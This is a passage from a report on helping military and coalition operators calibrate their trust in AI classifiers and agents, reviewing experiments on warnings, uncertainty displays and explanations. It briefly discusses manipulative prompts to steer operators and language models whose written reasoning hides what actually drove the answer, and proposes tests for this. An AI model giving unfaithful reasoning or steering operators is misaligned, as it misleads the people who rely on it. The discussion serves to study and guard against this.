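A warning that gets an operator to question a tool can also make her distrust it where it works well. Suppose a tool labels 95% of daytime images and 55% of night images correctly, an analyst labels 80% of either correctly, and a quarter of the images are taken at night. If she accepts every label, she gets 85% right. If a warning makes her label only the night images herself, she gets about 91% right. But if it makes her stop using the tool altogether, she gets 80% right, which is worse than if she had accepted every label.

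The message should therefore specify the condition it applies to. "This tool has been less accurate than you on night images" is better than a reminder that AI can make mistakes. The program should also tell the operator when the problem ends, since someone who has stopped using a tool will not see it improve. Designers can check for over-correction by measuring both over-reliance and under-reliance, as Srinivasan and Thomason did.

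A poor baseline can also lead a system to encourage over-trust. Ding and colleagues' chatbot started with a trustworthiness score of 92.5%, taken from a general knowledge test, so it classified every participant as under-trusting before the first task. Its message for under-trust told people they could rely on the system. On a battlefield task unlike the test, such a message could create the over-trust that prompts are supposed to prevent.

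### Informing or steering

A program could also change behaviour by misleading the operator. Srinivasan and Thomason displayed a message saying that the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra reasoning. The message did not help, but a false message that did would be tempting to use. Even truthful prompts can steer operators, because an operator with low trust sees only reasons to accept an answer, while one with high trust sees only reasons to doubt the same answer.

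Fukuchi and Yamada faced a milder version of this choice. They displayed the AI's raw confidence because, in a pilot, it guided people's decisions better than a more direct estimate of the AI's chance of success. That is reasonable in a letter-reading task, but in targeting, a number chosen for its effect on the officer could mislead anyone who later used it to judge the risk to civilians.

Srinivasan and Thomason warn against manipulation and recommend telling users that the AI is modelling their trust. In a coalition, operators should also know who set the thresholds, because the country that supplied a tool may want others to use it and may be too optimistic about its accuracy. Prompts to accept a recommendation to strike need particular caution, because an unnecessary check usually causes delay, while an unwarranted push to accept could cause deaths. A fair safeguard is to use only prompts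 that would still work if the operator knew exactly why they had appeared.

### Matching the prompt to the situation

No trial has compared all these prompts on military staff, so the choices below are judgements from the evidence on other people and tasks.

| Situation | Prompt | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions have just changed, and the tool is now clearly worse than the operator | A short message naming the change and suggesting a manual check | Withdraw it when the tool recovers, and tell the operator |
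| One output looks doubtful, whatever the operator's trust | Mark that output for checking | Use evidence that does not share the tool's likely errors |
| The operator keeps accepting poor outputs despite messages | Ask for the operator's own answer or a written reason first | Use it sparingly, because it is slow and people may treat it as a formality |
| The operator keeps rejecting a tool that is clearly better | Show both sets of results under the present conditions | Do not urge acceptance where a wrong output could kill |
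| Nobody knows whether the tool or the operator is better | State that the tool's reliability here is unknown, and ask for checked cases | Do not recommend either one |
| The image is too poor for both | Suggest another image or sensor | Check that one is available |
| The operator has too many cases to check | Alert a supervisor to share out the work | Do not add more messages to the operator's screen |
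| The operator has seconds to decide | Suggest one check that fits the time, or give no prompt | Give warnings about known faults beforehand |

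## Whether showing uncertainty speeds recalibration

Tomsett and colleagues propose showing the tool's uncertainty beside every output, which makes it unnecessary to estimate the operator's trust. Researchers have tested many such displays, but few have measured how quickly people adjust their trust.

### Reliance, decisions and speed

Showing a tool's uncertainty can change how often people follow the tool, improve their decisions, or help them adjust faster when the tool gets better or worse. Any of these effects can occur without the others. People may follow the tool more selectively without making better decisions, and a display that improves decisions while the tool's reliability is stable may not help people adjust faster when that reliability changes.

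Differences in recalibration speed are also hard to see in average accuracy. Suppose an analyst is right 80% of the time, and a classifier's accuracy drops from 90% to 60% halfway through 200 images. If he accepts 20 more labels before judging the images himself, he makes about four more mistakes than if he had switched immediately. If a display gets him to switch after five labels, he makes about one more. He adjusts four times as fast, but his accuracy over the whole session rises by only 1.5 percentage points, which most experiments are too small to detect.

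To measure how fast people recalibrate, researchers would have to change the tool's reliability partway through, give the uncertainty display to only some participants, and count the cases until each person's reliance settles. Reliability did fall partway through Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment, but every participant had the reliability indicator, so the experiment can't show what difference the indicator made.

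### Pilots in icing conditions

The closest trial is from aviation. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural-network aid to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw continual updates of its confidence.

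Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when that response was not working, which matters because wing and tail icing can require opposite recoveries.

The trial therefore shows better decisions by professionals in a realistic setting. The reversals are also a kind of fast adjustment, but each happened within a single encounter with ice. The aircraft's behaviour also warned the pilots that something was wrong. The reversals do not show how many approaches a pilot would need to adjust to an aid that had become less reliable.

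### Combat identification

Canadian researchers Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied combat identification, the task of telling friends from enemies before firing. They simulated a rifle-mounted device that queries a transponder on a soldier's helmet. A reply identifies a friend, but silence can mean an enemy or a friend without a working transponder. They told half of their 24 participants how reliable the device was. Those participants relied on it more appropriately, better adjusting their readiness to shoot to differences in its reliability.

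Knowing about a weakness does not always help. In another Canadian simulation, people playing infantry soldiers had a display of friendly positions. A 10-second delay in its updates made it far less useful, whether or not they knew about the delay. Even those who knew could hardly have worked out where everyone had moved during the delay.

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, separated reliance from decision quality more clearly. They asked 70 people from a Canadian university to find mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. A detection system drew a box around anything it took for a mine. It had two settings, both right on 83% of images:

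| Setting | Mine-free images with a false alarm | Mines missed | Boxes that were real mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low false alarm | 12% | 22% | 87% |
| High false alarm | 24% | 10% | 79% |

Participants used both settings, but the researchers told only half of them which one was on. Uninformed participants reported mines more readily on the high setting. Informed participants reported them about equally readily on both, which was sensible because the number of mines had not changed. They also trusted the system more.

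The information changed participants' reliance on the system but did not make them better at telling mines from other objects. They averaged 81% and 82% correct with the system's two settings, and 84% without the system after some practice. The experiment did not measure how quickly people adjusted.

The information was also faulty. According to the script, the high setting would give a false alarm on 24% of trials, but the true figure was 12%, because half the images contained mines. The printed script also pairs the high setting with finding fewer mines, although that setting found more. If the experimenters read it out as printed, the informed group's greater trust was based on a partly wrong description.

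### US Army experiments

*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023), a study by the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Texas at Dallas, directly tested how showing an AI's uncertainty affects people's decisions. The 445 participants, recruited online, read short descriptions and predicted outcomes, such as whether a student would pass a class. Some had no AI, some saw an AI's prediction, and some saw the prediction with its uncertainty. Each person judged 40 cases and learned the correct answer after each one. The AI was right in 76% to 88% of cases, depending on the topic.

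People who saw the uncertainty made more accurate decisions than those who saw only the prediction, and their confidence in their own answers better predicted whether they were right. Because the AI's reliability stayed the same throughout, the experiment does not measure how quickly people recalibrate.

The researchers estimated uncertainty by making 100 slightly altered copies of each case and recording how much the AI's probabilities varied. They then checked the estimates against the known answers, and they warn that using the method without those answers would be "reckless and naive". For this check, they squared the difference between the AI's probability and the truth, counted as 1 or 0, and found that a score of about 0.25 separated right predictions from wrong ones. The check is weaker than this result suggests, because a probability of 50% always scores 0.25 and right predictions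 will therefore nearly always score lower and wrong ones higher. It does not show that predictions made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, asked soldiers to judge from camouflage whether a figure walking towards them in virtual reality was a friend or an enemy. The figure started 50 or 75 metres away and always had a box around it. In some blocks, the soldiers also saw a simulated AI's estimate of the threat, shown as either a partly filled bar or a row of ten dots. The analysis included 29 of the 36 active-duty soldiers, as the researchers excluded those who were drowsy, unwell or performing very badly.

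Neither display had much effect on the overall error rate, but the displays seemed to change how soldiers judged distant figures in clear camouflage. With the box alone, 18% of soldiers' "enemy" answers and 38% of their "friendly" answers were wrong, so they were more careful about calling someone an enemy. With the dots, the error rates were 33% and 37%. With the bar, both were 39%, although the range printed for the "enemy" rate is 1% to 22%, so one of those numbers must be a misprint.

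Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trust the AI more when they cannot see the target well, but the plausible ranges for 18% and 33% overlap widely, so the difference may be chance. If real, the effect would be worrying, because the simulated AI was also least accurate at a distance, and a soldier who wrongly answers "enemy" may shoot a friend. The box alone gave no opinion on whether the figure was a friend, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the AI's opinion from the effect of its uncertainty. A programming error made the response times unusable.

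### Tools that keep changing

*Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper from the Army Research Laboratory by Marusich, Files and colleagues, explains why the speed of recalibration needs its own experiments. It points out that most studies of how trust develops use a machine whose reliability stays constant. In those studies, people's trust depends heavily on what it was a moment earlier, and they adjust it less as they gain experience. When a machine's reliability changes, trust can lag well behind. An operator with months of good results from a tool may therefore be the slowest to notice that it has deteriorated.

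The paper adds that the trust people report and the trust they show in their behaviour may respond differently to change. A study that asks for ratings could therefore find a different delay from one that records choices. The paper also says it may be too soon to judge whether showing uncertainty is enough to calibrate trust, which is a fair reading of the Army's experiments.

### Five confident mistakes

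The most detailed evidence on changes in trust over time comes from an experiment in which an AI's confidence display temporarily became misleading. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and a confidence percentage. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers. People judged whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether it was.

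A control group saw helpful confidence percentages throughout, while other groups saw misleading ones on questions 11 to 15. People who saw five wrong answers with high confidence later bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 in the control group, and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 89%. Seeing five right answers with low confidence had a smaller negative effect. After question 15, the control group earned 5.2 cents per question, compared with 4.2 for people who had seen right answers with low confidence and 4.0 for those who had seen wrong answers with high confidence.

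The very slow recovery that Dhuliawala and colleagues describe applies more to people's bets than to their judgements. In another comparison, people who had seen five confident mistakes judged 90% of the last 20 answers correctly, close to the control group's 92%, but bet only 5.3 cents, against 6.8. These bets measure trust only indirectly, since someone could bet 10 cents that the AI was wrong. A small bet shows that people doubted their own judgement of whether the AI was right. That doubt was reasonable, because nobody had told them that the misleading percentages were over.

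Apart from the misleading questions, the confidence percentages were also much more dependable than a real tool's. Every answer with confidence above 55% was right, and every answer below 45% was wrong. Anyone who accepted all the answers above 45% would have judged about 91% correctly, roughly the same as the control group. People used to a less dependable display might be less shocked by five exceptions.

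Distrust also spread from one kind of question to the other. When the AI was confidently wrong about only trivia or only mathematics, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind of question and by 0.53 cents on the other. Similarly, an analyst who catches a classifier making confident mistakes about trucks might doubt its labels for ships, even if those are as accurate as ever.

### How closely people follow stated confidence

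People seem to follow stated confidence even when it is a poor guide. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, to solve first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Each piece of advice was labelled to show whether the AI was highly, moderately or slightly confident.

Advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when right advice came with high confidence or wrong advice with low confidence, but by only 2 points when those confidence levels were reversed. The researchers' score for how much people reject correct advice, where higher is worse, rose from 0.54 to 6.29, and the corresponding score for accepting wrong advice rose from 0.14 to 0.46.

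Fregosi and colleagues call these cases calibrated and miscalibrated, but calibration is a property of many outputs together. A perfectly calibrated tool that states 90% confidence is still wrong one time in ten, and their method would count each of those errors as miscalibrated. Their results are better evidence of how closely people follow a confidence statement than of how much harm a badly calibrated tool does overall. People followed the statement even though it pointed the right way in only eight of the 15 puzzles with high or low confidence, little better than chance. The two conditions also used different puzzles, so differences in difficulty could explain some of the gap.

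An earlier experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found a similar effect on reliance. According to Fregosi and colleagues, people were more likely to trust the AI when its confidence was above 80% and more sceptical when it was below 60%. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy did not find that this made decisions more accurate, possibly because people knew little that the AI did not. An analyst with a second sensor or a recent intelligence report could make better use of a warning that the AI's confidence is low.

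None of these three experiments measured how quickly people adjust when the tool's accuracy changes. Dhuliawala's and Fregosi's experiments had no group that saw the AI's answers without confidence information, so they show that good confidence information is better than bad, but not that either is better than none.

There is even less evidence on language models. The trial by Qazi and colleagues showed the traffic light together with ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests, so the light's own effect is unknown, and six cases are too few to show how people adjust. The study plan *Yes, No, Maybe So* proposes to show intelligence analysts several outputs with uncertainty information and interview them about what they see. The interviews could reveal displays that analysts misread, but would not show whether analysts make better decisions or notice sooner when a model becomes unreliable.

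### Ways of showing uncertainty

Suppose an ally's classifier has labelled 18 of 20 test images correctly. A display could express this, or the doubt about a particular label, in several forms:

| Form | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "90%" | Short and precise | Looks the same after 20 tests as after 2,000 |
| Frequency | "Right in 18 of 20 tests" | Shows how much evidence there is | Takes longer to read |
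| Words | "Probably a truck" | Easy to take in | Different people attach different probabilities to the same word |
| Range | "Between 70% and 97%" | Shows doubt about the estimate itself | Even experts misread ranges |
| Separate marks | "Blurred image" or "Unfamiliar vehicle" | Suggests what to do next | The tool may confuse the two |

The choice between simple displays of uncertainty may matter less than designers expect. In a second online experiment, Marusich and colleagues found that people made similar decisions with several displays. The soldiers in virtual reality also made about as many errors with ten dots as with a bar, although Gardony and colleagues had expected the dots to work best.

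Expressing confidence in words is riskier in a coalition, because allies already differ in the thresholds they use. Fregosi and colleagues chose words partly because researchers disagree about whether 75% is high or medium confidence. Replacing the number with a word hides this disagreement without settling it. Numbers avoid this problem, but Marusich and colleagues note in a position paper that people struggle to take in many of them at once, and a picture may then be better. They also doubt that any single design is best for every task and person.

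Practice helps people use uncertainty displays. In an experiment described in the position paper, people combined several uncertain estimates of a location. They improved with feedback, even on kinds of display they had not practised with. In a follow-up, people who had practised were much faster at a different task of this type, though no more accurate. Countries could therefore train staff on uncertainty displays before a coalition forms, and some of that skill might carry over to an ally's unfamiliar display.

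### Separate marks for blurred and unfamiliar

An analyst cannot tell from a single score whether to get a sharper image of a blurred truck or look up a vehicle that is new to the tool. Gardony and colleagues describe their display as showing uncertainty from the AI's lack of knowledge, but it had one scale, from certainly friendly to certainly enemy. A figure whose camouflage is half hidden and one in an unknown uniform could both appear near the middle.

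*A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), an article on finding targets beyond the horizon, separates four problems in identifying an object: the evidence may be imprecise, it may belong to either of two objects close together, it may conflict with evidence from another source, or the object may be something not on the system's list. The article says that a system must convey such doubts to its users. It presents a method for calculating them but does not test how operators respond.

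Its use of "ambiguity" could also be misunderstood. It uses the word for doubt about which object a piece of evidence belongs to, but an image analyst might use it for a picture that fits two labels. The phrase "could be either of two vehicles" is longer but less likely to be misunderstood.

None of the military trials described above gave operators separate marks, so the case for them rests on reasoning. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness* describes a simulated mission on a military map display that pauses at decision points to assess users. Its designs show uncertainty about a target's identity as a label or as a dot that reveals more when the user points at it. Researchers could adapt this set-up without much difficulty to compare a single score with separate marks, and record whether users request another image for the blurred vehicle and consult intelligence reports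 for the unfamiliar one.

### When a display is worse than none

A misleading display can persuade an operator to rely on a tool he would otherwise ignore. Suppose staff test a classifier in the desert. It marks half its labels "high confidence" and is right on 95% of those and 60% of the rest. An analyst who is right 80% of the time accepts the high-confidence labels and judges the other images himself, so he gets about 88% right. Without the marks, he would do better to ignore the classifier, which is right 77.5% of the time overall, and get 80% right by judging every image himself.

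The operation then moves to the forest, where the classifier marks 90% of its labels "high confidence" but only 60% of those are right. If the analyst keeps to his rule, he gets 62% right, while an equally skilled colleague with no display still gets 80%. The better the display worked in the desert, the more reason he has to believe it in the forest. Once he notices the errors, he may also distrust the display for some time after it becomes reliable again, as the people in Dhuliawala's experiment did.

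This danger is greatest where data are scarce, because staff have to check each level of confidence separately. With 20 labelled images, a ten-level display would leave an average of two images for checking each level. A display with two or three levels therefore suits a new operation better than an exact percentage, which would imply more precision than the data support.

Staff can still detect a large drop in accuracy with a small sample. In the forest, they could find the correct answers for ten of the high-confidence labels and withdraw the display if three or more are wrong. This rule would wrongly withdraw the display about 1% of the time if the labels are still 95% accurate, and would catch the failure about 83% of the time if accuracy has fallen to 60%. Until staff have those ten answers, the screen should show "not tested in forest" instead of a confidence level.

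## Whether explanations speed recalibration

Tomsett and colleagues want AI tools to give a reason for each output as well as an uncertainty estimate. A high uncertainty score gives an analyst grounds to doubt one label, but a reason can also help her identify other labels to doubt. She might then adjust her trust after a couple of cases instead of dozens.

### Two vehicles and their camouflage

Tomsett and colleagues imagine an analyst watching for enemy vehicles through a coalition camera. A neural network labels each vehicle and shows which parts of the image influenced it. When a label appears, she takes four steps:

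1. She opens the explanation and sees that the network focused on the camouflage pattern.
2. She knows that the enemy uses several patterns and paints them on all types of vehicle. The developers may not have known this when they trained the network.
3. She concludes that the label may be wrong.
4. She remembers this weakness when she judges later labels.

Another vehicle then appears in a pattern the enemy has just introduced. The analyst doesn't know the pattern and the network wasn't trained on it, so the network's explanation may be meaningless. Her only warning not to trust the label is a report of high epistemic uncertainty.

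Tomsett and colleagues admit that the example is contrived. It also assumes that the analyst has time to open the explanation and reads it correctly. Many explanations of images are heat maps, which highlight the areas that influenced the network. If the map highlights the side of a vehicle, the network may have responded to its paint or to its shape. The analyst also needs current knowledge of how the enemy paints its vehicles, which perhaps only an ally has. Finally, she should discount the label without assuming it is false. If 70% of the vehicles in the area are trucks and paint is unrelated to vehicle type, a "truck" label based on the paint is still right 70% of the time.

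If all these assumptions hold, the gain in speed could be large. Suppose a classifier's accuracy has dropped from 90% to 60%, but an analyst is 90% sure that it has not. If she learns the correct answer after every image, she needs about 14 images on average to become 90% sure of the drop. Suppose also that explanations point to camouflage in 80% of images when the classifier is failing and in 5% when it is not. Two such explanations in a row would make her 97% sure of the drop, without any correct answers. But if the heat maps highlight camouflage in 60% of images even when the classifier is working well, she would need nearly 50 images.

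### Explanations compared with a confidence score

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people more than a simple confidence score does. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering law school admission questions. In most earlier experiments, the AI was much more accurate than the people, so they would have done best by always following it. Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, at 84% for the reviews and 65% for the admission questions.

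Some participants worked alone, and others saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted influential words for the reviews and short written arguments for the admission questions. Some explanations supported only the AI's answer, some also supported its second choice, and an adaptive version included support for the second choice only when the AI's confidence was low. Everyone learned the correct answer after each question.

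On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the answer. In none of the tasks did any type of explanation significantly improve accuracy over showing the answer and confidence alone.

Explanations may have had little to add once people could see the confidence score. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 it was more confident about and 18 of the 25 it was less confident about. Someone who accepted the AI's answers on the more confident half and was right on 82% of the other half would get 89% right overall, the same as people with the confidence score achieved on the beer reviews.

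On the beer reviews and admission questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations encourage people to accept the AI's answer whether or not it is correct. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews unaided, which may have taught them to be sceptical.

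People also liked some explanations that did not measurably help them. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw adaptive explanations with highlights chosen by a person found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but the first group was not significantly more accurate.

### The US Army's agents

Army experiments have had better results. They follow a model with three levels of information that an AI agent can show its operator: its plan, its reasons for the plan, and the outcome it predicts, including how uncertain that prediction is.

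Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, had people direct unmanned vehicles with the help of an agent that recommended one plan and offered a second. Each person did eight missions at each level of information, and the recommended plan was wrong in three of every eight. People made better choices as the display showed more information, without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload. In an Army review, *Humans and Autonomy*, Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) add that people with the two fuller displays accepted fewer bad plans and rejected fewer good ones. These choices are better evidence of calibration than the rise in reported trust, because trusting the agent more could have been a mistake when it was wrong so often.

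These operators had an advantage over Bansal's participants because they received alerts containing the outside information that made the agent's plans wrong, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. If the agent explained that it had chosen the fastest boat, and an alert required stealth, the operator could see the conflict at once.

In other Army experiments, more information did not always help. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), people supervised a convoy of three vehicles while an agent suggested route changes. When people had information only about their current route, seeing the agent's reasons made them less likely to accept bad suggestions, but adding ambiguous information made them more complacent again. When they also had information about the suggested route, the agent's reasons made little difference, and the ambiguous information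 seemed to make their choices worse and faster. A researcher who measured only decision time could have mistaken this for an improvement.

In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested displays for a robot that accompanies infantry. Among 45 students, trust rose during the experiment only in the group that saw the robot's status and reasons, and not in the group that also saw predictions and uncertainty. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they understood the situation. The researchers aimed to raise trust, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone's trust became more accurate.

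### Averages over many experiments

The Army's results may depend on its tasks, so averages across many kinds of task are useful. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), where XAI means explainable AI, combined 33 studies of classification tasks. Haag reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups.

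People with AI advice and explanations did better than people with no help (g = 0.52), but most of that benefit came from the advice. Explanations added only 0.09 compared with advice alone, which means the average person given explanations would do better than about 54% of people given advice alone. The effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest. The type of explanation made no significant difference. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, an earlier analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, found a positive overall effect, but according to Haag it covered only nine articles.

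Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments and compared each human-AI team with whichever of the two did better alone. On average the team did worse (g = −0.23), and neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. The person's skill relative to the AI's mattered much more. Teams beat both partners when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46) and did worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments they describe, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help.

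Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed the same experiments by whether people could learn from correct answers. Teams given explanations but no correct answers did clearly worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.31). Teams given both tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.3), though the plausible range is −0.18 to 0.48.

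This suggests that people need to find out when a convincing explanation accompanied a wrong answer. However, no experiment randomly varied whether people were told the correct answers, so other differences between the experiments could explain the result. A positive score also doesn't show that the explanations helped. Bansal's participants, who were told the correct answers and shown explanations, outperformed both the AI and people working alone, but so did those who were shown only the AI's confidence. The finding is still a warning for military use, where correct answers often arrive late or never.

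### When an explanation helps

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation is useful to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. This accounts for much of the evidence. Highlighted words rarely let a reader verify whether a review is positive without checking the rest. In one of Bansal's examples, a book review opened with praise and ended with criticism, and someone who stopped at the highlighted opening would have misjudged it. Similarly, a heat map that draws an analyst's eye to a truck's cab could make him miss the launch rails behind it.

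An explanation is worth reading only if it makes checking the tool's answer less work than doing the task from scratch. Suppose an analyst needs a minute to identify a vehicle. If the tool labels it a missile launcher and outlines the launch tube, she can zoom in and confirm the tube in ten seconds, without having to understand the network or believe the explanation. If she has to spend 50 seconds interpreting a chart of influential features, she might as well identify the vehicle unaided. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024) mentions research on this trade-off, which found that explanations can reduce over-reliance in some situations.

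An explanation can also show that the tool relied on something the operator can judge, such as the camouflage or the fastest boat. This helps even when checking the answer itself would be slow, but only if the operator has relevant knowledge that the tool lacks. A new arrival who knows nothing about the enemy's paint would gain little from learning that the network relied on it.

An explanation can also give reasons against the tool's answer. As intended, Bansal's adaptive explanations made people agree with the AI less when its confidence was low, but their accuracy barely changed, perhaps because they could not find a better answer. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, counter-arguments shown only to people with high trust reduced over-reliance, so when they are shown may matter. A counter-argument is most useful to an analyst if it includes something to look for, such as "a launcher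 of this type would have four axles".

### When an explanation misleads

An explanation can be unfaithful, meaning it does not reflect how the tool reached its answer. This is a particular risk with post hoc methods, which developers apply to a finished network. A common one, LIME, alters an input many times, records how the network's answer changes, and works out which parts of the input mattered most. Bansal's team used LIME for the review tasks.

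Tomsett and colleagues warn that many post hoc methods are hard to validate and that some fail basic sanity checks. In one such check, a researcher replaces what the network has learned with random numbers. If the heat map hardly changes, it was not showing what the network learned. It may just trace the outline of the vehicle, which looks sensible to an analyst because people also look there.

Some researchers conclude that high-stakes decisions should use only models simple enough to read directly. Those models avoid the problem, but Tomsett and colleagues point out that neural networks do well on images, audio and sensor data, which coalitions need to analyse. They hope for networks that are easier to interpret from the start. Until such networks exist, a coalition should test an explanation method before showing its results to operators, for example by repainting vehicles in test images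 and checking whether both the label and the heat map change.

Even a faithful explanation can persuade people without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations and more detailed advice led people to follow more of the AI's right advice but correct less of its wrong advice. For each percentage point that the share of right advice followed rose, the share of wrong advice corrected fell by 0.88 points, close to the one point expected if people had simply agreed with the AI more often. Persuasive explanations are therefore most harmful when a tool has deteriorated and the operator needs to stop trusting it.

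Too much explanation can also hinder operators. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), an AI that was right 58% of the time raised people's accuracy by about 7 percentage points when it gave no explanation. The gain was about 4 points with highlighted features, about 7 with similar examples, and about 5.5 with both. The margins of error overlap widely, so the highlighted features may have done no harm, but combining the two styles brought no visible benefit. An operator with a queue of images also has to spend time reading the explanations.

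### Written reasoning from language models

A language model can write out its reasoning, which is easier to read than a heat map, but the text may not describe the computation that produced the answer. The model may reach an answer early and then generate an argument for it. The answer may also depend on something the text leaves out, such as the wording of the question.

Staff can change the input to test whether a chatbot's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Suppose an analyst asks what a ship is carrying and adds that a senior officer suspects centrifuges. The chatbot answers "centrifuges" and cites the ship's route and owner. The analyst then asks again without mentioning the officer. If the answer changes to "machine tools", the officer's suspicion probably mattered, although the written reasoning left it out. Repeating each version several times would help rule out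 chance. Staff can also insert a false statement into the reasoning and have the chatbot continue from there. If the conclusion never changes, it may not depend on the reasoning.

Unfaithful reasoning can still help an analyst check an answer. If the chatbot cites a shipping manifest, she can open it, and if it lists farm machinery, she has found the mistake regardless of how the model reached its answer. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, similarly distinguishes remedies for over-reliance that get people to consider the evidence themselves from those that help them understand the AI.

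To recalibrate her trust, an analyst must predict which future answers will be wrong, so she needs to know what the model really relied on. If its reasoning cites shipping routes but its answers follow the questioner's suspicions, she will watch for unusual routes and miss the errors. For an intelligence report, requiring links to original sources is therefore safer than treating fluent reasoning as a sign of reliability.

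### Speed

Hardly any research has measured whether explanations help people adjust their trust faster. Mercado and colleagues recorded how long each decision took, but their agent was equally reliable in every block of missions. Of the 74 studies Berger and colleagues reviewed, only ten told people the correct answers, and only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed from one case to the next. In three studies for which they had case-level data, people learned to follow the better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

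Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, looked for changes over time among 418 members of the British public. Each person rated an AI's predictions about 15 images of skin lesions. Everyone saw a cancer score, a heat map and a reliability score, which was low when the image was unlike the training data. Participants received different introductions, one of which showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's prediction.

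Compared with a minimal introduction, this warning affected people's ratings of individual predictions. It did not affect their overall trust in the system once the analysis controlled for differences between people, such as their general tendency to trust AI. The warning improved the match between trust and performance on only some measures. Choosing examples that made the AI look good or bad had little effect.

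Ventura and colleagues also report that experience did not improve calibration, but their evidence is weak. Participants never found out whether the predictions were right, so they had little to learn from. The researchers also could not reliably model calibration from case to case, so they analysed how trust ratings changed instead.

They also suggest that people noticed how accurate the AI's predictions were, because the set of images each person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their ratings were. But this could happen even if nobody noticed. If everyone gave a rating of 70%, people whose AI was right 70% of the time would look perfectly calibrated, and those whose AI was right 50% of the time would look 20 points too trusting. The set of images explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

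### Explanations and uncertainty together

Tomsett and colleagues' two vehicles suggest that operators need both kinds of information. Barnes and colleagues summarise the most direct test, a follow-up to Mercado's experiment. All participants saw the agent's plans and reasons. Some displays also showed predictions, and others showed predictions with their uncertainty. Showing uncertainty improved people's choices, most clearly by helping them reject the agent's plan when the alternative was better. Reported trust did not rise significantly, which is not a problem if people are rejecting the right plans. However, a later experiment with the squad robot found no advantage in adding uncertainty to predictions.

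Adding uncertainty to explanations helped in the Army's follow-up, but adding explanations to confidence did not help in Bansal's experiment. The tasks were very different, though, and the Army's experiment had no group that saw uncertainty without explanations, so the explanations may or may not have contributed to the benefit. To find out, researchers would need four groups (neither, uncertainty only, explanations only, and both) and a tool whose accuracy drops partway through the experiment.

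In the meantime, designers can base what the display explains on the type of uncertainty. When a blurred shape could be a truck or a launcher, the tool can point out the features that support each label, so the analyst knows what to look for in a sharper image. When the vehicle is unlike anything in the training data, the tool should withhold the heat map and mark the vehicle as unfamiliar, because a plausible explanation could lead the analyst to dismiss a justified doubt.

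## Using and testing AI tools across a coalition

Operators need to know something about a tool to interpret its uncertainty scores and explanations. For example, staff can ask their own country's developers whether a classifier was trained on images of snow, but secrecy rules may prevent an ally's developers from answering the same question.

### What operators need and allies withhold

In May 2026, Major General Paul Lynch, NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, said that sharing AI-processed intelligence raises questions about whose model to use, its training data, its documented assumptions, its confidence threshold and the context (Wentling, 2026, *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says*). An operator needs answers to most of these questions, but an ally may have good reasons not to give them.

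| Information | Why the operator needs it | Why an ally may withhold it |
|---|---|---|
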